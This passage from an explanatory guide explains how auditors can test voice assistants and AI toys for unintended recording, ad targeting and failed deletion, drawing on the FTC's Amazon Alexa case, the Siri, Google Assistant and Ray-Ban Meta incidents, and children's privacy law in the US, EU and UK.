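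Before starting, the auditor records that the only outcome will be whether an account sees at least one ad for aquarium supplies during a fixed round of 100 websites, two weeks after the last question. Someone who doesn't know which group each account belongs to judges the ads. Without these rules, the auditor might be tempted to keep searching until an aquarium ad appeared.

Suppose that seven of the ten aquarium accounts see such an ad, compared with one of the ten controls. If the questions made no difference, the same eight accounts would have seen the ad anyway, and only the random assignment would have put so many of them in the aquarium group. The chance of getting at least seven of the eight there is

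[C(10,7) × C(10,1) + C(10,8) × C(10,0)] / C(20,8) = 1,245 / 125,970 ≈ 0.01

where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A result with a 1% probability is good evidence that information about the conversations reached an advertising system. It doesn't identify who passed it on, which could be the maker, a supplier or the parent's app.

If the groups don't differ, the auditor learns much less. Suppose sharing raises an account's chance of seeing an aquarium ad from 10% to 30%. With ten accounts in each group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the experiment would detect the sharing only about 14% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the experiment would need around 60 accounts in each group.

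Even if a larger experiment found no targeting, it wouldn't show that Bruno's maker left the data unused. Perhaps no aquarium shop was advertising that week, or the maker used the conversations for training instead. In a real example, Iqbal and colleagues found no targeting in the bids after installing skills but before talking to them, yet Amazon had already recorded two interests for the health-and-fitness account.

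### What the US government found at Amazon

A government investigator can demand internal records, and this power made a large difference in the 2023 case against Amazon. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated Alexa and sent Amazon its first formal demand for information in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) contains the allegations.

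More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon kept voice recordings indefinitely by default, but told customers they could view, hear and delete them at any time, and assured parents they could do the same with their children's recordings.

| | What customers could see | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted voice recordings | The play button and the text disappeared | Until mid-2019, Amazon kept the transcripts in other data stores and used them to improve its products |
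| Deleted location data | A control for deleting it | Between January 2018 and early 2022, Amazon often kept copies in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach |
| Staff access to recordings | Nothing | From August 2018 to September 2019, 30,000 employees had access, and about half had no business need for it |

A parent or auditor who checked the app after a deletion request would have seen the same thing as if the deletion had succeeded. According to the complaint, customers had "no way of determining whether Amazon has fully satisfied their deletion requests".

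According to the records, Amazon discovered the location problem in February 2018 and treated it as fixed that October. In April 2019, it found that the problem remained, and it took corrective action in September. It then found further deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022.

No court tested these allegations at trial. Amazon denied breaking the law and said it continuously audits its deletion controls. It settled for a $25 million civil penalty, and the court has entered the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

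The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete voice and location data when customers ask and prohibits it from misrepresenting how it keeps or deletes such data. Amazon must also find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again.

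Amazon may not use deleted data to create or improve a model or other product, but it may keep using products it made before the deletion.

For ten years, Amazon must record deletion requests and its responses, and it must keep each record for five years. The FTC can demand documents, pose as a customer, and interview employees who agree to it. An FTC investigator could therefore submit a deletion request and then demand the company's internal record of it, which an outside auditor can't do.

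### Why outsiders can't prove deletion

Tests by outsiders cannot prove that a company erased every copy of a deleted recording, no matter how many find no trace of it. A company could move a copy to an archive that it never visibly uses. If its app and its responses to access requests were identical to those of a company that erased every copy, every test an outsider could run would give the same result for both.

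Access to the company's systems helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an investigator will find every copy of a recording. Amazon had full access to its own storage and wrongly believed for six months that it had fixed the location problem. Before searching, an investigator has to know where copies might be, including backups, transcripts, test data and suppliers' servers.

### What certifications and commissioned audits examine

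Under the 2023 order, an Amazon vice president must certify every year for ten years that the company has met the requirements and knows of no significant failure that it hasn't corrected or disclosed. The vice president may rely on what senior staff and experts know. In late 2018, an honest executive could have signed such a statement about location data, since the company thought it had solved the problem. The order also requires Amazon to run a privacy programme for 20 years and test its safeguards annually. However, the programme covers only location data, not voice recordings, and Amazon does the testing itself.

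An outside auditor is more independent, although the company usually pays for the work and agrees on its scope. The available evidence comes from social media. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines audits of YouTube and Meta under the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans ads targeted by profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or political opinions. YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers having no option to select sensitive categories. Meta's auditor, EY, noted that the "data controller" was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign.

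Neither point shows whether the platforms' systems used sensitive data. Even if a menu has no option for "people with diabetes", software could still infer the condition from other behaviour. A contract establishes who is responsible for a breach, but it doesn't show whether one occurred. An audit of a voice assistant could have the same gap if the auditor read the deletion policy and the supplier contracts but never checked whether a recording had actually been deleted.

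If the auditor did look, a small sample could still miss many failures. Finding no failures in 60 randomly chosen deletion requests would put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. With one request for each of Alexa's 800,000 child profiles, that would allow up to about 40,000 failures. The bound also applies only to the databases the auditor searched, and in Amazon's case the alleged copies were in places that the deletion software didn't reach.

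A stronger audit would combine tests from outside the company with access to its storage. The auditor would speak invented names, such as "Plimbolo", to ordinary retail devices, using accounts the company didn't know were the auditor's, and then delete the recordings as any customer would. After the deletion deadline, the auditor would tell the company which accounts it had used and search the company's storage for the names, including backups and transcripts.

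## Learning from recording incidents and lawsuits

A journalist, a few contractors and a customer, none of them auditors, uncovered several of the best-known recording failures of the past decade by reading an activity log or hearing the recordings at work. For each case, an auditor can ask which test would have found the failure sooner.

### A faulty touch panel, 2017

Google designed its Home Mini speaker to take a request after someone said the wake word or held a finger on top. In October 2017, shortly before the speaker went on sale, Artem Russakovskii, founder of the news site Android Police, noticed that his review unit kept switching itself on. His activity log showed thousands of recordings he hadn't asked for, because the speaker had been sending sound to Google almost continuously.

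Google admitted that the touch panel on some early units registered touches nobody had made, so the speaker behaved as if someone were holding a finger on it. Google disabled the touch control with a software update, later removed it permanently, and deleted the recordings it had triggered. The company said only a small number of speakers had the fault, but outsiders couldn't check this.

The wake-word detector wasn't to blame, so a search for phrases that sound like "OK Google" would have missed the cause. A much simpler test, leaving the speaker in a silent room for an hour and checking the log for any entries, would have exposed the fault. This test is best done before measuring background traffic, because a faulty unit's constant uploads could be mistaken for normal idle traffic and push the threshold for detecting speech far too high. The auditor also needs several units, since a laboratory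 that bought one healthy Home Mini would have found nothing.

### Contractors who heard accidental recordings, 2019

Amazon, Google and Apple told customers that they used recordings to improve their assistants, but didn't make clear that people would listen to the recordings. Workers revealed this in 2019. Bloomberg reported in April on the staff who transcribed Alexa recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported on Google's reviewers, after one let its journalists hear more than a thousand recordings. The journalists judged that 153 came from conversations in which nobody had said the wake word. Google confirmed that language experts reviewed about 0.2% of recordings, and said the leak had broken its security rules.

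The 153 recordings were roughly 15% of what the journalists heard, but that isn't a misactivation rate. The reviewer may have picked out the most troubling examples, and Google may have sent unclear recordings for review more often than clear ones.

Later that month, an Apple subcontractor described similar work on Siri. Levine (2026) writes in *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* that workers in Ireland heard up to 1,000 recordings a day, some with medical details or intimate moments, along with data on the user's location and contacts. Apple acknowledged that people reviewed a small share of Siri requests, suspended the work and later made it opt-in. None of these disclosures showed how many accidental recordings the reviewers had heard in total.

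Playback tests can reveal accidental recordings, but not who hears them. An auditor could test for human review by speaking the name of an invented company that has its own website, then watching for visitors. VRT reported that Google's reviewers looked up names to spell them correctly. At a review rate of 0.2%, the auditor would need about 1,500 recordings for a 95% chance that a reviewer hears at least one, since 1 − 0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.95. The reviewer might still not look up the name, so the auditor would learn very little if nobody visited. If someone did visit, the auditor would have to rule out automated software.

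Workers were again the source in February 2026, when two Swedish newspapers reported on Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta. According to Fortune (2026), Sama's workers described reviewing highly intimate footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The Swedish report also contributed to a lawsuit, separate from the October 2026 case described below.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

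Customers sued Google and Apple within weeks of the 2019 disclosures. Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, published by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, traces the Siri case to the whistleblower reports. *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the settlement terms for Apple, and the same court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* sets out those for Google. The figures for claims and payments come from Levine and from Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*.

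| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| Who could claim | US owners whose private conversations Apple obtained, or third parties received, after an unintended activation | US buyers of Google's own devices; users and household members whom the Assistant recorded by mistake or whose recordings went to outside reviewers |
| Period | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |
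| Claims | About 2.19 million | About 1.49 million |
| Payment | About $8 per device | Roughly $18–56 for buyers and $2–10 for the privacy group (expected) |
| Status | Payments began in January 2026 | Final approval on October 13, 2026; payments must wait until the court enters judgment |

Both companies denied the allegations and settled before trial, so no court decided how often the assistants recorded people by mistake. According to the notice in the Google case, the settlement "does not mean that any law was broken".

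The number of claims doesn't measure how common unintended activations were either. Siri claimants had to swear that one had happened during a private conversation, so only people who had noticed one could honestly claim. About 97% of the estimated 85.2 million eligible users didn't claim. Some may never have had an unintended activation, while others may not have noticed it, may have overlooked the email or may have decided a few dollars weren't worth the trouble.

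The Google settlement pays people more for having bought a device than for having been recorded by one. During the litigation, the court let buyers sue as a class but refused to certify a class of people recorded by mistake. The settlement covers both groups and divides the fund in proportion to points. A buyer gets four points for each device, up to three devices, while a person in the privacy group gets one point.

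The court's notice defines a "False Accept" as a recording sent to Google because the device detected a wake word that nobody had spoken. This definition excludes the 2017 Home Mini fault, in which the device responded to a touch that never happened. An auditor would do better to count any activation the user didn't ask for as a mistake, whatever triggered it.

Two of the Siri plaintiffs said they saw ads for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them near their devices. Apple denied ever using Siri data to build marketing profiles. Both brands advertise widely, so two matches are weak evidence. The right test would have been a planted-interest experiment with control accounts, like the one proposed for the talking bear Bruno.

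Levine also reports that the court sanctioned Apple in June 2024 for letting an automatic deletion policy destroy Siri recordings relevant to the case. Privacy auditors normally hope to find scheduled deletion, but here it removed some of the best evidence of what Siri had recorded. A device maker could reduce this conflict by deleting the audio and keeping a count of suspected misactivations for each software version. In the settlement, Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, but outsiders can't confirm the deletion.

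### Ray-Ban Meta glasses, October 2026

Meta promises in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) that the glasses' assistant, Meta AI, will activate when the glasses "detect the wake word", such as "Hey Meta". A wearer can also activate it by pressing and holding the touchpad, and a few commands, such as "pause music" while music is playing, work without the wake word. Meta warns that it also stores recordings from unintended activations. If its systems recognise one as a "false wake", it deletes the recording within 90 days of detection. It keeps other recordings for up to a year unless the owner deletes them sooner, and trained reviewers may hear them.

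An accidental recording in the log doesn't necessarily break this promise, because the promise, like Amazon's about uploads, depends on what the device detects. An activation would be much harder to excuse if the owner had switched the wake word off and nobody had touched the glasses.

In *Big surprise*, Keverenge (2026) reported on October 13 that an owner of Meta's glasses had found ordinary conversations saved as audio and transcripts in the Meta AI app. The owner, who described the problem on Reddit, had not said "Hey Meta" and had turned off the "Respond without Hey Meta" setting. Three pairs of glasses from two generations had done the same thing, apparently after a recent update to their firmware (built-in software). An internal notification light had sometimes come on during normal conversation. Several other owners described similar activations, but Keverenge's outlet, Android Authority,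 had not reproduced the fault and had no evidence that it was widespread.

Within hours, Meta replied that "this issue has been resolved" and that people could review and delete their voice logs. Android Authority had asked whether an update was responsible and what happened to the audio, but Meta answered neither question. TechSpot's headline, *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026), goes further than Meta's reply, which acknowledged an issue but didn't describe it or confirm the owners' account.

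A customer then sued Meta in federal court in California on October 19. *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) summarises the complaint in the case, *Subia v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiff bought his glasses in January 2026 and wore them daily. He alleges that they recorded sensitive discussions, including some with doctors and financial institutions, and that these now appear in his log. He is suing under California's wiretapping law and seeks to represent Californian buyers with the same experience. By November 27, Meta had not responded in court and no judge had certified a class.

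| | Owners' reports | Meta's statement | Allegations in *Subia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Glasses saved conversations without the wake word | An unspecified "issue", now resolved | Glasses recorded conversations and sent them to Meta without the speakers' consent |
| Cause | Unknown; began after a firmware update | Not given | Unknown; cites the reports about an update |
| Scale | One owner's three pairs, and several other owners | Not given | A proposed class of Californian buyers, of unknown size |
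| Evidence | Log entries, and a light that came on | None offered | Entries in the plaintiff's log, and other users' reports |

Keverenge describes an internal light meant for the wearer, but Levine's summary of the complaint refers to the "recording light", which could also mean the outward-facing one that warns bystanders. If only the internal light came on, the people talking to the wearer had no warning.

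The two reports also point to different causes. Turning off voice activation seemed to stop the recordings, according to TechRadar's *Meta says it has fixed an issue where Ray-Ban Meta glasses were...*. That would fit a wake-word detector that had started to trigger too easily. But Schoon (2026), in *Meta says it has fixed an issue that let its Ray-Ban smart...*, reported that some users had not enabled the wake word, which suggests the fault was elsewhere, perhaps in the touchpad or in the software that opens a follow-up window. An auditor could have narrowed down the cause by playing the same speech to the glasses with the wake word on and then off, without touching them.

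According to TechSpot, Meta's support staff had advised the owner to delete the voice history, turn off automatic updates and withdraw permission to use the microphone and camera. Deleting the history would have made the fault harder to investigate by removing the owner's main evidence, and turning off updates could have blocked a later fix. Anyone who finds unexpected recordings should first export or photograph the log and write down the software version.

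Meta promised to delete recordings of false wakes within 90 days of its systems detecting the mistake. If it had recognised all these recordings as false wakes by October 13, it would have to delete them by January 11, 2027. But Meta hasn't said whether its systems detected them, and it may have to preserve the same recordings as evidence in the lawsuit. A recording still in an owner's log in February would therefore be a reason to question Meta, but it wouldn't prove that Meta broke its promise.

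### Retesting after each update

If the owners are right about the timing, an auditor could have correctly passed the glasses before the update, and that finding would have been out of date within weeks. Each test result applies to one version of the software, and De Clark and colleagues went through four versions of the Alexa app during a single audit.

Besides the country, language and settings, the auditor therefore records the firmware version, the app version and the phone's operating system at the start and end of each test. The auditor also records the date and time, because a maker can change its server software without changing any version number on the device. Meta didn't say whether it had fixed the glasses or its servers.

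Keeping one device on the old firmware helps to distinguish the effects of a firmware update from those of a server change. If both devices start to misactivate on the same day, the likely cause is a change on the server. If only the updated device does, the new firmware is the most likely cause. The auditor should then repeat the comparison with other units, in case one of the first two is defective.

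After each update, the auditor runs a regression test, which is a fixed set of checks that shows whether something that used to work has broken. For an always-listening device, the set could include:

- an hour of silence
- ten hours of recorded speech without the wake word
- a list of phrases that sound like the wake word
- 100 genuine wake words, to confirm that the device still responds
- an hour of speech with the wake word disabled, and another with the microphone muted.

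The auditor records the light, the network traffic and the log throughout. In the last check, any activation is a failure, so the auditor doesn't need to establish what triggered it. Glasses may need a dummy head for these tests, since they can sense whether someone is wearing them.

Because both versions hear identical recordings, the auditor can compare them phrase by phrase. Suppose that two phrases activate only the old version and nine activate only the new one. If the update made no difference, each of the 11 phrases would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that at least nine would fall in the new group is

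(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 3%

This is fair evidence that the update made the device worse. But with monthly updates, an auditor who raised the alarm at every 3% result would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm a year. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test before publishing.

A fixed test also becomes predictable. A deceptive maker could use acoustic fingerprints, like those Amazon stored on the Echo, to make its device ignore a published set of test recordings. To guard against this, the auditor can keep some recordings secret and add new ones each round, comparing device versions only on recordings played to both.

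### Monitoring in volunteers' homes

Some faults appear only on certain units, or in situations that nobody thought to test in the laboratory. To catch these, an auditor could recruit volunteers who already own the device and monitor it continuously, starting well before an update to establish a normal rate for comparison.

The auditor doesn't need to collect the recordings. Each evening, volunteers could use an app to review the day's log entries and mark which ones they had intended. The app would then send the auditor only the number of unintended entries, their lengths and the software version. A light sensor on a speaker could independently record the times of activations, since the log may leave some out. Everybody in the household should agree to take part. Glasses are harder to audit this way, because the log may contain the words of strangers who haven't agreed to take part.

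An audit needs many volunteers to reliably catch a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of devices, a group of 30 has a 26% chance of including an affected one, while a group of 300 has a 95% chance. Makers often release an update to some customers before others, so the auditor also has to check which volunteers have received it.

### Faults that nobody notices

Known incidents are a biased sample of all recording failures. Russakovskii found the Home Mini fault because his speaker visibly switched itself on and Google gave him a log to check. The owner of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses also had a log and a light. If a device with neither had the same fault, its owner would probably never find out.

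Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare brands. Suppose one maker has ten faults and its customers notice half of them, while another has 40 and its customers notice one in twenty. The first maker would have five reported incidents and the second only two, despite having four times as many faults. Sales also distort the comparison, because a popular device has more owners who might notice a problem. According to Levine, the *Subia* complaint puts Meta's sales of camera-equipped glasses at more than 7 million pairs in a year.

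Even a visible sign works only if someone pays attention to it. Participants in Mahmood and colleagues' study didn't react to most of the unintended activations, although the Echo's light came on each time. Failures on a maker's servers are harder to notice. The 2019 disclosures depended on workers willing to talk, and the US government could describe Amazon's deletion failures only after demanding the company's records.

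This bias gives makers a reason not to show customers a complete log, since customers could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. An auditor can partly correct for the bias by testing how visible mistakes are. The auditor would set off the device with a phrase that resembles its wake word, then ask someone who doesn't know about the test to work out from the light and the log what the device recorded. If that person can't tell, a lack of complaints about the product shouldn't count in its favor.

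## Legal limits on children's voice data and who can demand proof

A maker can broaden its own privacy policy to allow more data collection, but it can't change a limit set by law. Children's data is subject to more legal limits than most data. In the United States, these come mainly from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Federal Trade Commission's rule under it, which protect children under 13. European law also covers older children. California is about to stop sales of most AI toys (toys that use a language model to hold open-ended conversations).

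### What COPPA requires

The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, published in the eCFR, applies to online services aimed at children and to other services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. Before collecting personal information, the company must tell a parent what it will collect and get consent in a way that reliably reaches an adult, such as a card payment or a video call with trained staff. Personal information includes recordings of a child's voice and anything the company learns from the child about the family and combines with an identifier, such as a device's serial number.

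Parents must be able to allow collection but refuse sharing with third parties, unless the service can't work without that sharing. A supplier that only helps run the service doesn't count as a third party, but it becomes one if it uses the data for anything else. Suppose Bruno, the fictional talking bear, sends speech to an outside company for transcription. If that company also trains its own models on the recordings, Bruno's maker may need separate consent from parents. The toy's network traffic would look the same either way, so an auditor would have to see the contract.

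The FTC's 2025 amendments to the rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026). A company may no longer keep a child's personal information indefinitely. It must publish a retention policy that states its purposes, its business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a toy maker has published a timeframe, but not whether the company follows it.

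The rule also defines deleted data as data that is no longer in retrievable form and cannot be retrieved "in the normal course of business". A backup that staff could restore, even if they never do, would arguably fail the first condition.

The other important amendment added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, to the list of personal information. The FTC explains in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that it dropped a proposal to include all "data derived from voice data" because some of that data can't identify anyone. But it kept the test of whether an identifier "can be used" to recognise a person, and rejected requests to change this to "is used".

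This wording matters for toys that send processed sound instead of audio, because such data can still reveal who is speaking, as it did with the occupancy sensor described earlier. If an auditor could use the data Bruno uploads to tell two children apart, that would be evidence that the data is a biometric identifier, even if the maker never used it to identify anyone.

COPPA also has a limited data minimisation rule, which bars companies from making a game or other activity depend on a child disclosing more than is reasonably necessary to take part. An auditor can test this by leaving out the child's birthday or surname and seeing whether the toy still works. The FTC considered defining "activity" more precisely but decided not to, so it isn't clear whether the rule applies to each feature or to the toy as a whole.

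### Does deleting the audio remove the need for consent?

A company doesn't need a parent's consent to collect a child's voice if it meets all of these conditions:

- it collects the audio file "and no other personal information"
- it uses the audio only to respond to a specific request from the child
- it doesn't disclose the audio
- it deletes the audio immediately after responding
- its online privacy notice explains how it uses and deletes the audio.

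The exception began as a 2017 policy, the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule*. Companies had asked whether they needed parental consent to turn a child's speech into text and immediately delete the recording. The FTC answered that holding a recording even briefly counts as collecting it, but that it wouldn't take action against such companies if the voice only replaced typing, noting that some children can't write yet.

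Neither the policy nor the rule directly addresses a toy that deletes the audio but keeps the transcript. Applied to Bruno, the wording suggests these answers:

| What Bruno does | Does the exception apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "What do penguins eat?" and deletes the audio and text | Probably | The voice only replaces typing |
| Keeps the question as text, with no link to a child, account or device | Possibly | The text identifies nobody, but keeping it may count as another use of the audio |
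| Keeps transcripts under the family's account | Probably not | Text about the child, combined with an identifier, is personal information |
| Asks for the child's name | No | The 2017 policy excludes requests for personal information |
| Recognises which sibling is speaking | No | Identification is another use of the audio |
| Uploads a child's conversation after a misactivation | No | The child made no request |

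The third row is the usual arrangement for a toy that remembers earlier chats or shows them to parents. A child might tell Bruno, "My dad is in hospital." If the maker stores that sentence under the bear's serial number, it has collected information about a parent from a child and combined it with an identifier. The maker therefore needs consent for the transcript, whatever it does with the audio.

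The exception can be read even more strictly. Every internet upload carries an IP address, which the rule gives as an example of an identifier, so "no other personal information" could exclude every connected toy from the exception. The FTC can hardly have intended this, since it wrote the 2017 policy for internet-connected devices. A separate exception covers identifiers used only to run a service, and it makes sense to read the two together. Even then, they would not cover a stored transcript about the child's family.

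The last row of the table is a serious problem for an always-listening toy without parental consent. Even a very good wake-word detector makes mistakes, and any mistake that uploads a child's voice falls outside the exception. One family's consent doesn't cover a visiting friend, because the rule requires consent from a parent of each child whose data the company collects.

An auditor can test this by setting up the toy but stopping before the consent step. An adult then asks it a question containing an invented word and records the network traffic. If the toy uses a server to answer, the maker must be relying on the exception for children's speech. The auditor then completes the consent step and looks for the question in the parent's app. If the question appears there, the maker kept a transcript from before it had consent. COPPA doesn't protect the adult's speech, but the test shows how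 the toy would treat a child's.

### Programmes that approve their own members

Companies can also join a safe harbor, a self-regulatory programme approved by the FTC. A company that follows the programme's guidelines counts as complying with most of the COPPA rule. The programme must review each member's privacy policies, practices and claims at least once a year, and publish a list of its members and the services it has certified.

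It is therefore easy to check membership but not the quality of the review. Programmes must keep the results for at least three years and show them to the FTC on request, but don't have to publish them. The rule doesn't specify laboratory tests, so a reviewer could approve a toy without measuring its misactivations or recording its traffic. By April 2028, programmes must report to the FTC on their technological capabilities for assessing members. These reports may show how many programmes do such tests.

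### Europe and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it have no special exception for voice clips. A recording of a child is personal data, and so is a transcript linked to the child, so any use of either needs a legal basis, such as consent. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 (13 in the UK).

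The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The purpose must be specific, so "improving our services" is a weak justification for recording all day. The company must also be able to show that it complies. If Bruno works equally well when its maker deletes recordings after an hour, a regulator can ask why the maker keeps them for a month. An auditor's test of how well Bruno works with less data would be useful evidence.

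The UK children's code applies this principle to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Its standard for connected toys recommends a clear signal, such as a light, when the toy collects personal data, and an easy way to switch off listening. An auditor can check the signal by comparing video of the toy with a record of its network traffic. Failing to follow the code isn't automatically illegal, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account.

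Product laws add requirements for the toy itself, and several of them are still being phased in:

| Law | What it adds for a talking toy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data minimisation; access to one's own data | Applies since May 25, 2018 |
| UK children's code | Signals and controls for connected toys | In full effect since September 2, 2021 |
| UK product security regime | No shared default passwords; a published period for security updates | Applies since April 29, 2024 |
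| EU Radio Equipment Directive, privacy requirements | Built-in safeguards for personal data | Apply since August 1, 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Data minimisation in the product; a secure way to erase data | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026; main requirements from December 11, 2027 |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | A safety assessment that considers mental health; a digital product passport | In force since January 1, 2026; applies from August 1, 2030 |

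The Cyber Resilience Act will probably be the most useful of these to an auditor, because it makes data minimisation a condition for selling the product. It also classes internet-connected toys that talk or film as "important" products. Makers can assess these toys themselves only if they follow recognised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do it. Toys put on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless their makers substantially change them later. The reporting duties cover exploited security flaws and serious incidents, so a maker probably wouldn't have to report an oversensitive wake-word detector.

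The British product security regime barely addresses recording, so a toy could meet all the regime's requirements and still upload every word its microphone picks up.

### California's pause on AI toys

The final text of California's Senate Bill 867, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling or offering to a retailer any toy that includes a "companion chatbot". The governor signed the bill on September 10, 2026. The bill defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Earlier drafts set the age at 18, as CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows.

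The law expires on January 1, 2031, but its text gives no start date. Ordinary California laws take effect on the first January 1 at least 90 days after enactment, which here is January 1, 2027. Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reported the same date. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, a statement by the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, describes a four-year moratorium, which is consistent with that date.

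The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Ordinary smart speakers are exempt if they neither sustain such a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. An auditor could test for a continuing relationship by telling a toy about a goldfish on Monday and asking about it on Tuesday. If the toy's answer includes details from Monday, that is evidence of a continuing relationship, and also that the toy or its maker kept something from the first conversation.

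The ban covers toys with chatbots, regardless of what they record. It would cover a bear that runs its chatbot entirely on the device and sends no data, but not a bear that uploads speech all day and replies with a few fixed phrases. Families can keep the toys they already own, so COPPA's limits will still matter for those toys while the ban lasts.

### Who can demand evidence

Most of the rules above limit what happens on a company's servers, which an auditor can't inspect without permission. Other people and organisations can demand at least some of the missing evidence:

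| Who | What they can obtain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Internal documents, written answers and testimony | Chooses which companies to investigate |
| EU and UK data protection regulators | Information about data processing, including through audits of the company | May struggle to enforce demands against a company abroad |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Technical documents and, where necessary, the software inside a product | Examine the product more than the maker's later use of data |
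| Courts | Documents and testimony requested by the parties to a lawsuit | Somebody has to sue, and many cases settle first |
| Approved COPPA programmes | Whatever members must provide for the annual review | Membership is voluntary and results can stay private |
| Parents | Their own child's data | Can't tell whether the company has handed over everything |

The FTC's power made the 2023 Amazon case possible, and the agency still uses it against technology companies. It recently subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, according to CBS News (2026). The FTC can also demand information for a study without first accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it began such a study of chatbots' effects on children and teenagers (Alston & Bird, 2025).

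Market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU law, can buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. Both powers are particularly useful for auditing toys. A maker that doesn't know who is buying can't supply a specially prepared toy, though the toy's software might still detect that it is in a laboratory.

Parents can obtain less, but they don't need to persuade a regulator to act. Under COPPA, they can review any personal information the company collected from their child, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company may then end the service, so an auditor should ask to see the data before asking for deletion. The COPPA rule sets no deadline for a reply, while the GDPR normally allows a company one month, which it can extend by two more for complex requests.

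An auditor who uses invented children will have trouble requesting their data under COPPA, because that right belongs to the parent of a real child. Recruiting a few families and agreeing on harmless test phrases with them makes more sense. In Europe, adult testers can request their own data.

State attorneys general can investigate too, and sometimes have to act when a company goes bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes how 40 attorneys general intervened in October over the private conversations, including children's, held by a bankrupt chatbot company. They warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access. A toy maker's customers could face the same risk, so an auditor should check what the toy maker's policy promises if the business is sold.

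Retailers have no legal power to demand evidence, but they can refuse to sell a toy without it. *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered Toys From Digital Shelves* (Toy News Online, 2026) reported on December 3 that Amazon had removed several AI toys and would now require approval, including on data privacy, before sale. *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season* (Coleman, 2026) reported that other retailers were also removing such toys. The removals followed reports of inappropriate replies, not secret recording, so it isn't clear how closely Amazon will check what the toys collect.

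### Cases against toy makers

The FTC's latest case against a toy maker appears to be its September 2025 settlement with Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14. The robots need a phone app to work, and the FTC alleged that the app contained another company's software, which collected children's locations. Apitor claimed in its privacy policy that it complied with COPPA, but it hadn't asked parents for consent, according to The Record's *FTC fines toy manufacturer for allowing Chinese third-party to collect kids' data*.

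An outsider could probably have found this by recording the app's traffic, much as Andow and colleagues did for Furby BOOM!. The case also shows why an auditor should test a toy's app as well as its microphone.

The FTC waived the settlement's $500,000 penalty because Apitor couldn't pay, MLex's *US FTC, robot toy company settle COPPA claims* (2025) reported. Apitor still has to run a compliance programme and accept long-term monitoring, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Targets Children’s Privacy Violations in Settlements*. Losing access to American shops may deter a small foreign company more than a fine would.

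In an earlier case that did involve children's recordings, VTech agreed to pay $650,000 in January 2018, according to JD Supra. Its Kid Connect app let children send text and audio messages to contacts their parents had approved. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the talking doll My Friend Cayla in 2017 as a hidden surveillance device. The regulator did not have to prove that anyone had misused a recording, because German law prohibited disguised transmitters.

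None of these cases tested the voice exception on an AI toy. Two senators asked the FTC in March to investigate Mattel and other toy companies, but their concern was the marketing of AI toys to children too young for them (Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

### Should the rules be stricter?

Children's advocates want tighter limits on collection itself. The Center for Digital Democracy (2024) and its allies told the FTC that generative AI chatbots increase the risk of mass data collection and targeted advertising. A coalition of state attorneys general argued that even data held briefly can be stolen or misused. When the FTC asked whether to exempt biometric data that companies promptly delete, one opponent pointed out that deletion is hard to verify. The FTC created no such exemption beyond the one for children's audio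 files.

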